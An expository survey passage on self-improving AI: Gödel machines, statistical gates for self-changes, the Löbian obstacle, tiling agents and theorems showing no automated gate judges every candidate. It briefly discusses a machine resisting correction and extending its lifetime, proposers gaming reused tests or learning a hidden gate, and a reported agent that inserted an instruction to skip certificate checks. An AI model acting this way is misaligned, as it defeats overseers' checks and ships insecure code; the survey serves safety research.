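A machine that does not switch keeps searching, so the right side of the target theorem includes the value of whatever the searcher might find later, minus the reward lost by searching. Proof search takes processor time that the solver could have used to earn rewards, and the reward axioms can also subtract reward for each instruction. The machine can therefore prove that it should search less, and it might give the searcher a smaller share of the processor. If one simple action always yields the most reward, the machine might delete the searcher.

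Schmidhuber contrasts this with theoretical methods that ignore constant overhead. AIXItl, the resource-limited version of AIXI, begins by examining every proof up to length L, which takes on the order of L × 2^L steps, or about 10^32 steps for L = 100. Standard measures of an algorithm's efficiency leave out this set-up phase because its length is constant, but a machine with a finite life earns no reward during that phase. If a Gödel machine starts with AIXItl as its solver, in a world where it earns a reward whenever it presses a lever, it could find a short proof that it should stop the set-up and start pressing.

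### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber's main theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and that the designers can express the utility function in the formal language. Under these assumptions, any switch the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows almost directly from the target theorem, an inequality whose right side is the utility of waiting. If a better switchprog were going to turn up soon enough to be worth the wait, the utility of waiting would already include its value, and the inequality would be false.

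The same reasoning covers later rewrites. If the switchprog replaces the searcher, its value depends on everything the new searcher does later, so the machine does not need a separate check for changes to the original check.

"Globally optimal" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because the theorem compares a switch only with what the current searcher would produce if it carried on. If that searcher is so slow that it would find nothing better for years, a modest improvement counts as globally optimal. The machine may also never find a provable rewrite, and any it does find need not be the best program for the hardware.

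Consistency is also a weak requirement, because axioms that do not contradict one another can still include a false claim about the world. The machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial and carry it out.

The theorem also doesn't make the machine easier to control. The machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement scores better under the old one, so it has the same reason to resist outside correction as the realistic agents described by Everitt and colleagues. It can also take steps to extend its lifetime. Schmidhuber sees nothing to stop a machine with a hundred-year lifetime from spending ten years building faster hardware, if it can prove that doing so is beneficial.

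### One easy proof and one hard one

Suppose the solver is a company's spam filter, which sorts mail for ten hours a day while the searcher works at night. More mail arrives than the filter can handle. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each message it sorts correctly and nothing for a mistake. It takes 10 milliseconds to sort each message and spends 6 of them looking up the sender in an unsorted list. At that speed it handles 3.6 million messages a day.

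One night the searcher considers a switchprog that sorts the list and installs a lookup routine that takes only 1 millisecond. Each message would then take 5 milliseconds. If the installation takes the first second of the morning, the filter would handle 7,199,800 messages that day.

The machine has to prove that the new routine always returns the same answer as the old one, that the running times are as stated, and that the next night's search will go ahead as before, all of which are facts about code and hardware. The filter will still correctly sort every message that the old one would have, and it will process nearly twice as many messages. Because the searcher is unchanged, it can still find any better rewrite it would have found the next night. The machine doesn't need to know how accurate the filter is because, as Schmidhuber points out, a proof technique only has to determine which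 of two utilities is higher, without calculating either.

Suppose the searcher considers a rule that blocks any message with a link to a website less than a week old. The rule would raise the filter's accuracy from 95 to 97 percent, but this depends on what spammers and customers will send. If the environment axioms allow any computable pattern of mail, the rule will block more good mail than spam under some patterns. The axioms could state how likely each pattern is, but weighing them all could take far longer than the machine's lifetime. The designers might instead add an axiom that future mail resembles the 1,000 saved messages. That would make the proof much shorter, but the axiom would be false because spammers change their methods.

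A machine that rewrites its code only after proving a benefit must ignore some real improvements, even if it has perfect knowledge of the world and unlimited computing power. This follows from Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Moser and colleagues reach a related conclusion about gates in general. A machine with limited computing power must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long for it to find in time. However, its finite life removes some theoretical difficulties. Many of the best-known impossibility results concern programs that must work on infinitely many inputs, and Schmidhuber argues that these results are irrelevant to a machine that will only ever meet a limited number of events.

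### Axioms, utility and the length of the search

AERA, the architecture of Nivel and colleagues, starts from assumptions that are hard to reconcile with a Gödel machine, although Schmidhuber co-wrote the AERA report. They assume that nobody can fully describe the system's surroundings in advance, because the surroundings are too complex and may enter states that the designers never foresaw. But somebody has to write a Gödel machine's environment axioms before it starts. Schmidhuber replies that these axioms can be very general, for example that the world follows some unknown computable probability distribution. However, general axioms support few useful proofs, as with the spam rule, and more specific axioms are more likely to be false.

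AERA must also tolerate inconsistent knowledge. In ordinary logic a single contradiction implies every statement, so a Gödel machine with contradictory axioms could prove any target theorem, and its gate would accept any change. Schmidhuber suggests expressing predictions as probabilities. If the machine has proved that an event is 99 percent likely and the event doesn't happen, there is no contradiction. This protects the machine from surprising observations, but not from contradictory axioms written by its designers.

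Writing a general utility function is hard for similar reasons. An AERA system has several goals and constraints with different priorities, and it may postpone some of them when resources run short. The designers of a Gödel machine would have to settle all these trade-offs beforehand, in one formula that also covers situations they have not imagined.

Even with good axioms, finding a proof can take impractically long. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof technique a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the technique's length. Suppose a technique of 20 instructions, each chosen from a set of ten, would prove a target theorem in 1,000 steps. Its share is 1 part in 10^20, so the searcher may need about 10^23 steps to find the proof. At a billion steps a second, that is about three million years. The search still has what Schmidhuber calls an optimal order of complexity, because the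 factor of 10^20 doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task. Orders of complexity ignore such constants, however large. *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, a set of slides by Schmidhuber, gives the example of a method that takes n³ + 10^1000 steps, which counts as n³ plus a constant.

A Gödel machine could in principle remove such delays by rewriting its proof searcher, but it has to find the first proof with the original, slow searcher. Designers can help by supplying useful theorems as extra axioms at the start.

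Large changes are especially hard to justify because the proof must cover all later rewrites. To replace its searcher, the machine must prove something about every rewrite that the new searcher will make. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits how far the machine can rely on a successor's proofs. Schmidhuber expected limited rewrites to be easier. In his example, a robot has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that it should leave now and decide the details later.

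### Steps towards an implementation

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber tried to turn the design into a working program. Their paper in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011) identifies three obstacles in the original specification. A sum of rewards over future time steps is awkward to program. The target theorem does not specify how the decision to switch leads to the switchprog. The specification also leaves unclear how the machine's memory represents the environment, the rewards and the end of its life.

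They solved all three with continuations, a programming-language device that explicitly records what a program will do next. In the revised theorem, the machine compares two continuations of a predicted future state. One waits until time t and then runs the switchprog, while the other carries on as usual. The utility of a continuation is the expected reward in the present state plus the expected utility of the state and continuation that follow the next instruction.

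In this version, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also take the utility function from the machine's state at the time of the decision. They take the model of the world from the future state, since the machine may have learned more by then. If the utility function also came from the future state, the machine could rewrite its goals in any way, as the hedonistic chess agent did.

The machine can search for a proof of benefit in two ways. It can generate theorems from the axioms until one matches the target. It can also invent a switchprog, a program that would rewrite its code, and simulate itself both with and without the rewrite until it can show which is better or time t has passed. A full simulation would take about as long as the lifetime it simulates, so the second method works only if something settles the comparison early.

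In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), Steunebrink described Sleight, a virtual machine he had written in which a running program can inspect and change its own code, variables and pending operations. Sleight divides the program's work into blocks so small that, on an average desktop computer, the program has about 50 million chances a second to inspect or change itself. A program can cripple itself, but it cannot crash the virtual machine. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

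He was still encoding the rules by which Sleight executes programs, which the searcher needs before it can prove anything about its own code. He also wondered how well existing theorem provers would work, since they are usually designed to reason about facts that don't change, and here the prover is part of the running program it reasons about. Steunebrink was working on AERA at the same time, and doubted that anyone could simply start a Gödel machine and wait. He thought people might have to guide such systems as they develop, testing and correcting them along the way.

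The 2011 paper calls adding a searcher to an existing program "always harmless". Even if the searcher took half the processor time, a computer twice as fast would make up for it. But a system on fixed hardware can't move to a faster computer, and the slowdown may cause a solver with deadlines to miss them. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function tends to become a poor program.

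### What better theorem provers change

Schmidhuber answered the objection that automated provers needed human help. He pointed to results such as the four colour theorem, whose proof relies heavily on computers. His answer is much stronger now that AI systems prove research-level theorems and proof checkers verify the results line by line. Moser and colleagues, for example, wrote their three main theorems on self-improvement in the language of the proof checker Lean. Programmers have also produced machine-checked proofs for substantial software, including the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4.

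CompCert's proof establishes that the compiled program behaves as the source program specifies. The spam filter's faster lookup routine needs a similar proof, so proving this easy case is probably feasible. Better provers could also shorten the search by trying promising steps first instead of listing every possibility.

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true. The benefit of the spam rule, for example, still depends on what spammers do next. Axioms about hardware can also be false, because they describe a physical object. The proofs about seL4 assume that the processor works correctly, and Schmidhuber thought that the most realistic Gödel machine would treat its own hardware as fallible and prove only that statements are probably true. A stronger prover may even increase the danger from a false axiom, because it will sooner find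 the harmful rewrites that the axiom seems to justify.

### Statistical certificates in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a language-model system from 2025, drops the proof and relies on testing. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approach between the two. Its gate accepts a change only with a statistical certificate, and it limits the probability that the system will ever accept a change that brings no improvement.

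The test works like a series of bets. The designers fix the candidate and then collect fresh examples. On each one, the gate subtracts the current system's score from the candidate's to get a difference X between −1 and 1. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each example, multiplies it by 1 + λX, where λ is the fraction it bets. If the candidate is no better, the expected wealth never rises, so the chance of ever reaching 40 is at most 1 in 40.

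The gate divides a total error budget δ among all attempts, including failed ones. It can, for example, allow attempt k an error probability of δ/(k(k+1)). These allowances never add up to more than δ, however long the system runs. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt is allowed 0.025 and needs a wealth of 40. If λ = 0.5, the candidate can reach this by being right ten times when the current system is wrong, and never being wrong when the current system is right. The tenth attempt needs a wealth of 2,200, or nineteen such cases.

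Small improvements take many examples to certify. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many examples are sufficient in a simpler test with a fixed sample size. About 2,400 examples are enough for a 90 percent chance of accepting a gain of ten percentage points on the first attempt, and about 236,000 are enough for a gain of one point.

Without such a test, errors are common. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations, each with 40 rounds, in which a program that calculates integrals could change how finely it divided each interval. At one accuracy setting, a gate that tested candidates on eight sampled tasks accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5 percent of the runs. They also tried their own gate on an image classifier, where it accepted one new version and rejected the next. They present this as a demonstration that the procedure runs, since two attempts cannot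 establish a long-run error rate.

The certificate is much weaker than a Gödel machine's proof. It compares the candidate only with the current system on a declared score, not with everything that further search might find. The system also must not change the evaluator, the test data or the record of the error budget. Wu and colleagues protect these components, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite its gate. This restriction is an advantage for a designer who wants control.

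A limit on the chance of even one mistake can make a gate reject many useful changes. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) instead limit the expected proportion of harmful changes among those accepted, in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. Their gate, TRUST, can therefore take more risk after it has accepted more changes. A language model reads the history and chooses how much of the remaining error budget to allocate to each candidate. It must choose before the test results come in and cannot exceed the budget, so poor choices can make TRUST miss improvements but cannot break the guarantee.

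Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, using two language models and three sets of reading and programming tasks. When the gate accepted any candidate with a higher test score, an average of 45.59 percent of accepted changes made the agent worse, compared with 2.78 percent under TRUST. The largest performance drop during a run averaged 4.963 percentage points with the simpler gate and 0.047 with TRUST. TRUST also produced the largest final gain, an average of 24.84 points.

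The gate uses test tasks more than once, which can make a bad candidate look better than it is. The guarantee depends on an upper limit that designers set for this effect, and it no longer holds if the proposer learns to exploit the tasks beyond that limit. TRUST can also tolerate a small loss in each change. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ten accepted changes could together lower performance by almost ten points without any of them counting as harmful. Wu and colleagues note that earlier research on updates to medical prediction models had studied this kind of decline under the name "bio-creep". Every harmful change also counts equally toward the permitted proportion, whether it ruins the agent or barely exceeds the tolerance.

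## Whether an agent can prove that its successor is safe

The designers keep Wu and Gao's statistical gates fixed, so the gates never have to approve their own replacements. An agent that may rewrite all of itself has a harder task. If it acts only on what it has proved safe, it will try to build a successor that follows the same rule, but it must first prove that the rule leads to safe actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that the most straightforward agent of this kind cannot prove this, even if the successor uses exactly the same reasoning. They called this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, whose theorem causes it. They also introduced the term "tiling", by analogy with floor tiles, for a design whose agents approve successors of the same design.

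### Trust without prediction

An agent cannot foresee everything a smarter successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as smart. It therefore cannot prove each of the successor's actions safe individually, and needs to know whether the successor reasons well. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations and concluded from this that it would play to win.

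Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises their argument that the usual theory of expected utility does not allow for it. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, for example, works out what its successor would do after every possible history. Fallenstein and Soares therefore studied agents that use formal proofs. They thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered proof the best available model of abstract reasoning.

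*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes such an agent. Its proposer, the "suggester", returns an action and a proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as a fallback, such as doing nothing. Its gate, the "verifier", checks the proof. If the proof is wrong or missing, the agent takes the fallback action. The designers don't have to trust the suggester, because a bad suggestion won't come with a valid proof.

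This agent does at least as well as its fallback, because it either takes the fallback action or has a proof that its action is no worse. This argument assumes that whatever the agent's proof system proves is true. A designer reasoning from outside the system can accept that assumption without proof, but an agent that wants to build a successor of the same design has to repeat the argument as a formal proof, so it must also prove the assumption.

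### Löb's theorem

Let T be a proof system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for arithmetic. Write □p for the statement "T proves p", and T ⊢ p for the fact that T does prove it. Löb's theorem is then:

if T ⊢ (□p → p), then T ⊢ p.

In words, T can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" only when it can prove p itself. This is surprising because the implication seems harmless to assume for any p.

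The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, "if ψ is provable, then p". If ψ is provable, then T can also prove that ψ is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Together with ψ this yields p, so p is provable as well. T can carry out this argument, so T proves □ψ → □p. By assumption, T also proves □p → p. Combining the two gives □ψ → p, which is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. T can then prove □ψ, and p follows.

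If p is the statement 0 = 1, then □p → p means that T does not prove a contradiction. A system that proves this about itself must therefore prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### A chain of three agents

Suppose three programs, A, B and C, will control a dam one after another. A may build B, and B may build C. All three use the same proof system, T, and each may act only after proving that its action is safe, meaning that the action will not cause the reservoir to overflow.

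A does not know which gates B will open. From B's code, however, it can prove that if B takes an action, then T proves that action safe. A wants to conclude that if B takes an action, the action is safe. The missing step, for every action a, is

□safe(a) → safe(a).

To approve its successor B, agent A must prove in its theory T that, for every action, if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves that every action is safe, including keeping all the gates shut during a flood. So either A cannot approve B, or A's proofs cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

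Adding the missing step to T as an axiom does not help if B will also use the enlarged system. The axiom would then have to cover proofs in that system, and Löb's theorem applies there too.

The obvious repair is to give A more axioms than B. Let T0 be ordinary mathematics. Let T1 be T0 plus, for each statement, the axiom that if T0 proves the statement, then it is true. Let T2 add the same axioms about T1. If A uses T2, B uses T1 and C uses T0, then A can rely on B's proofs and B can rely on C's. But C cannot approve another program that uses T0 unless it can work out exactly what that program will do. Fallenstein and Soares find this solution unsatisfactory, noting that an agent that starts with T7 can rewrite itself only seven times in this way.

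The limit on the number of rewrites is not very serious for a system with a finite life, because its designers can start it at a high enough level. A system that rewrote itself a billion times a second for a billion years would use about 3 × 10^25 levels, and the designers could write a higher starting level in 26 digits. However, the system still could not hand over to a successor on its own level or rely on the proofs of another agent at that level, and every rewrite would leave it with fewer axioms.

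### When trust leads to endless delay

Too much trust causes a different failure, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's only goal is for someone to press a button at some point. At each step it can press the button or leave itself unchanged and wait. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

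Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent that fully trusts its own proof system can formalise this argument. An agent that uses ordinary mathematics cannot prove that its later self's proofs are reliable, so it cannot formalise the argument and presses the button. The Löbian obstacle blocks many harmless rewrites, but here it prevents a bad decision, and a proposed way round it must still prevent that decision. *a simple model of the loebstacle* similarly says that the strongest patches lead to contradictions and that weaker ones can lead to indefinite procrastination.

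### Why Gödel machines have the same problem

A Gödel machine that is considering a new searcher with the same proof system is in the same position as A. Fallenstein and Soares point out a second problem, which arises because the machine must prove that switching is strictly better than not switching. If it doesn't switch, it keeps its present searcher, whose axioms it cannot prove to be free of contradiction. A searcher with contradictory axioms could prove anything, so it might happen to approve the best possible program. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any switch is better than not switching.

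The objection is strongest when a rewrite changes the searcher. If a rewrite only speeds up a spam filter's lookup routine, the same searcher runs afterwards whether or not the machine switches, so the searcher's unknown contribution may cancel out of the comparison between the two options.

### Three ways to rely on a successor's proofs

The 2013 paper's parametric approach lets every agent in the chain use the same proof system. The system contains a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. When a successor proves a statement about κ, the agent may accept it only with κ − 1 in place of κ, and only if κ is above zero. If B proves that the dam will be safe for κ steps after B takes over, A can conclude that B will keep it safe for κ − 1 steps. If A's own step is also safe, the total is κ steps, the same guarantee that B gave. C can use the same rule, and no agent in the chain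 has to use weaker axioms.

This approach also avoids procrastination. The button agent cannot prove that κ is above zero, so it cannot rely on a successor to press the button later and has to press it now. But every guarantee covers only κ steps, and the agent never learns what κ is. Someone outside the system can see that the reasoning is valid for every finite κ and conclude that the dam stays safe indefinitely, but the agent cannot draw this conclusion.

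*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* implements a related version, model polymorphism, in a theorem prover. An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews* observed that self-updating programs motivated the work but that nobody appeared to have tried it on one, and warned that it might fail at scale in ways that are hard to predict.

Another approach uses an infinite sequence of proof systems in which each can rely on the next. In the earliest version, Marcello's Waterfall, the agent trusts its future self so strongly that the procrastination paradox returns. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that a modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, avoids the paradox.

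Fallenstein and Soares explain how an agent can use a sequence of this kind. Each system proves that the next one is reliable for statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check ψ(ℓ) for any given ℓ, such as "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". If such a statement is false, a finite calculation can find an ℓ for which ψ(ℓ) is false, so a system that proved the statement would contradict itself. The agent therefore only needs to know that the next system is free of contradictions, which is much less than knowing that everything it proves is true.

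Comparing two plans by total discounted utility also fits this form. Fallenstein and Soares cut off each plan's total at some finite step. They score the rest of the new plan as if it were perfect and the rest of the old plan as worthless, and require the new plan to score at least as high as the old one wherever the totals are cut off. Both exaggerations shrink towards zero as the cutoffs move further into the future. But a goal with no deadline, such as pressing the button eventually, does not fit this form. Designers have to give up such goals or add a discount or a deadline to them.

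### Replacing certainty with probability

Löb's theorem is about proof, so the obstacle might disappear for an agent that only claims its successor is probably right. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents an approach by Paul Christiano, designed to avoid the obstacle, that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about those probabilities. Fallenstein later found that the procrastination paradox affects this approach in almost the same form as it affects proof-based agents.

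Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a more developed theory of this kind. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. If traders could buy and sell bets on the statements at prices set by these probabilities, no trader with an efficient strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes such beliefs as hard but not impossible to exploit, because a bettor with much more computing power could always find some error.

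Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. For example, its current probability for a statement, given that it will assign the statement a probability above 90 percent after another year of computation, will be at least about 90 percent. This does not require the inductor to assume that all its later beliefs are true, which is the assumption that Löb's theorem makes problematic.

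This property holds only in the limit of long computation, and the theory gives no useful bound on how long a particular inductor will take to acquire it. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Finally, the result is about beliefs, so an agent could trust its successor's opinions about the dam without knowing that the successor will have the goal of keeping the water in.

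### Proofs of limited length

A real agent can only write proofs up to some length. Let □_n p mean that T proves p in at most n characters. For any particular n, T can prove that no proof of a contradiction in T has n characters or fewer. One way is to list every text of up to n characters and check that none is such a proof, but this is impractical even for n = 100, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 texts.

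In the 1980s, the logician Pavel Pudlák found that standard proof systems have much shorter proofs, whose length grows at most in proportion to n. He also proved that the minimum length grows almost in proportion to n, so the proofs cannot be made much shorter than that.

An agent can therefore prove that a successor with the same axioms is safe, as long as the successor uses only short proofs. But if this safety proof takes more than one character for each character in the longest proof the successor may use, each agent in a chain keeps all its axioms but is limited to shorter proofs than the one before. For example, suppose it takes ten characters for each one. If agent A can handle proofs of a billion characters, it can prove that B is safe if B is limited to 100 million, and B can do the same for C if C is limited to 10 million.

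The agents would avoid this expense if they had one general argument that covered every length at once. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed why they cannot have it. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than a certain minimum rate. Critch proved that

if T ⊢ for all k, (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)), then T ⊢ for all k > k̂, p(k),

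where k̂ is some fixed number. Let p(k) be the statement that a successor with proof limit k never lets the dam overflow. If T has a general proof that short proofs of this statement are reliable, it can also prove directly that every successor above the threshold k̂ is safe. As in the unlimited case, the agent gets general trust only where it could have done without it.

Critch's theorem is compatible with Pudlák's because a general proof would need very little extra text to apply to a particular limit. For a limit of one billion, an agent would only need to insert a ten-digit number. Pudlák's method needs a new proof for each limit, and the one for a billion would be roughly a billion characters long. Limited computing thus removes the absolute ban on self-trust, but self-trust then requires long proofs.

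The bounded theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Critch considers a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof, within k characters, that the opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Each copy seems to be waiting for the other, and dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whom Critch asked all predicted at first that both would defect. Two differently written programs that follow this principle also cooperate if k is large enough.

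This works because each program is written to cooperate once it finds the proof. The statement "if there is a short proof that the programs cooperate, then they cooperate" is therefore provable, and the bounded theorem then gives a proof that they cooperate. A proof that the dam is safe does not make the dam safe, so A cannot obtain safety in the same way.

### Later work on tiling

Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it would not modify that self given the chance. They also apply this idea to people. An AI that trusted its operators in this sense would have no incentive to interfere when they tried to modify it or shut it down.

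Many ordinary agents do not trust their later selves. Suppose a perfect predictor is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor will ask the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor will give the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an ordinary agent will refuse. An ordinary agent that foresees the offer therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay. Demski and colleagues instead use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays without having to rewrite itself.

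In one version of this theory, the agent chooses its entire policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the environment responds only to its outward actions. For every policy with self-modifications, there is then one without them that behaves the same way and earns as much. They find this result unsatisfying because nothing in it resembles trust. The agent has already decided what to do in every situation, which no bounded agent could do.

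In another version, the agent chooses one action at a time and knows how it will make later decisions but not what they will be. The proof then needs much stronger assumptions. A self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and cannot trigger further modifications. The agent must also not underestimate the value of its best later choice, even before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They concede that this assumption almost violates the principle behind Vingean reflection, and they have only conjectures about how to replace it with a realistic account of limited computing power.

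Both theorems show that an agent has no reason to change, but they don't show that it can improve safely. These agents already follow the best available procedure, so they would gain nothing from a faster or smarter successor. A bounded agent would gain from such a successor, but it still has to decide whether to trust it.

### Evidence instead of proof

Engineers can object that the problem comes from an unrealistic demand for proof. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the Gödel machine as a theoretical upper limit and describes current self-improving agents as systems that turn experience and feedback into lasting changes. Löb's theorem does not block an agent that edits its prompt and then passes a test suite, because the agent has not proved anything about its successor.

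This is a good answer for a system whose gate stays fixed, because the designers decide whether to rely on the gate and the system never has to justify it. The answer is weaker for a system that may replace its gate, because test results from the old gate do not show what the new one will accept. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat trust in successors as a matter of evidence and warn that changes to the improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification.

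Fallenstein and Soares also reply that some of these problems do not depend on proof. The button agent's argument for waiting only requires that it trust its later self enough, whether because of a theorem or a good record. They expect self-improving systems to use formal logic whenever they need very high confidence in a property of a successor's code.

The confidence required in each change can be very high. If each of a million changes is 99.9999 percent likely to be safe, and the risks are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is only about 37 percent. Raising that chance to 99 percent requires cutting the risk from each change to about 1 in 100 million. If tests were the only evidence, the system would need about 300 million trials without a failure to rule out a higher failure rate with 95 percent confidence, and it would have to repeat them for every change.

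More testing does not help if the tests measure the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of changes in which every round raises the score on a bounded test while the true score falls. Pu and colleagues describe a less artificial case, in which Roesner and Kohno experimented on an agent that could edit its own improvement procedure. Its benchmark included tasks that used untrustworthy security certificates, and the agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

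## What an automated test of a proposed change can guarantee

Löb's theorem does not constrain gates that rely on tests, but Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can judge every possible candidate correctly if candidates may run for any length of time.

### Every gate misjudges some candidate

Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a program and use a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if, on the input 0, it eventually stops and prints 1. It scores 0 if it prints anything else or runs forever. A candidate q improves on the current program p if q scores 1 and p scores 0. The gate V takes both programs as input and always outputs "accept" or "reject" in finite time. There is no other limit on how long the gate or the candidate may run.

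Suppose V is both sound and complete, so that it accepts every improvement and nothing else. Let p be a program that prints 0 and stops. Now write a candidate q that works as follows:

1. Run V on the pair (p, q).
2. If V accepts, print 0.
3. If V rejects, print 1.

If V accepts q, then q prints 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound because it has accepted a program that is not an improvement. If V rejects q, then q prints 1, so V is not complete because it has rejected an improvement. V always answers, so one of these must happen, and no gate can be both sound and complete (Theorem 1). A rejected q never goes into service, but the rejection is still a mistake, because an operator who overrode it would get a better program.

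In step 1, q can pass its own complete code to V, although this looks circular. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in his recursion theorem that, for any mechanical procedure that turns one program into another, some program behaves exactly like the program that the procedure makes from it. Here the procedure takes a program e and writes a program that runs V on (p, e), then prints 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. The program that the theorem provides is q, so q runs V on (p, q).

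The proof uses a simple score for convenience, but it works for any true score that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, as long as one program scores better than another. The candidate then behaves like the worse program if the gate accepts it and like the better one if the gate rejects it. The result also covers pipelines in which one model proposes changes, another reviews them and a third applies them, because a single program can simulate all three.

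Theorem 1 is close to Rice's theorem. In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once the current program p is fixed, "better than p" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues acknowledge the connection, and say that their proof adds an explicit candidate that uses the gate against itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats Rice's theorem as limiting recursive self-improvement without ruling it out. That seems right, because the gate only has to be right about the programs that the proposer actually writes, not about all programs.

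### Searching, randomness and secrecy

Moser and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that it is also impossible to build a gate that always finds an improvement when the proposer's list contains one. This task is easier than judging every candidate, because the gate can skip the hard cases, but it is impossible even if the gate can read the proposer's code. In their proof, the proposer lists a candidate q first and then lists the current program p over and over. When q runs, it computes which program the gate picks from this list, then prints 0 if the gate picks q and 1 otherwise. If the gate picks q, it has picked a non-improvement. If it doesn't, q is the only improvement on the list and the gate has missed it.

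Randomness does not help either. Suppose the gate may toss coins and has to be right only two thirds of the time on each pair of programs. If it always stops, however the coins fall, it can use only finitely many coin sequences on each pair. An ordinary program could then run the gate on every sequence (1,024 of them if the gate tosses ten coins) and take the majority answer, which would always be right. Theorem 1 rules out such a program, so the random gate cannot exist.

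Hiding the gate's code prevents a proposer from building q on purpose, but q still exists, so the gate is still wrong about some candidate. Secrecy can be useful in practice, because a proposer that knows nothing about the gate would produce q only by accident. Moser and colleagues warn that this protection wears away, since every acceptance or rejection helps the proposer predict the next one, and a reviewer's written comments help even more. A gate that changes its behaviour after each query is also wrong about some candidate in each state, because in that state it is equivalent to an ordinary gate.

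The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program that always computes an answer. The candidate cannot run the person as a subroutine to learn the verdict. Moser and colleagues call this a design lesson rather than a loophole, because the theorem limits only what automation can guarantee by itself.

A human reviewer might not be a sound and complete gate either. Reviewers have no general method for telling whether a program will ever stop, and a candidate could act on a good guess about their verdict. The exemption also disappears if designers replace the reviewers with a model trained to imitate them, because the model is a program.

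### What a gate that demands proofs must miss

Theorem 1 rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete. A gate that requires proofs, like a Gödel machine's, is sound if its axioms are true, but it necessarily misses some real improvements. Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many.

A program could write out every valid proof and so eventually list every change that the gate would accept. But no program can list every true improvement. q improves on p only if p scores 0, and p may score 0 by running forever, which waiting cannot confirm. A program could use a complete list to determine whether any given program ever prints 1, which is impossible in general. If the gate missed only a finite number of improvements, someone could complete its list by adding them by hand, so it must miss infinitely many.

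With this score, the gate misses an improvement only when the current program runs forever and the axioms are too weak to prove that it does. If the current program stops and prints 0, a record of the candidate printing 1 is enough to prove an improvement. With a more realistic goal, such as filtering all future mail correctly, proofs about the candidate are hard too.

### Limits that restore the guarantee

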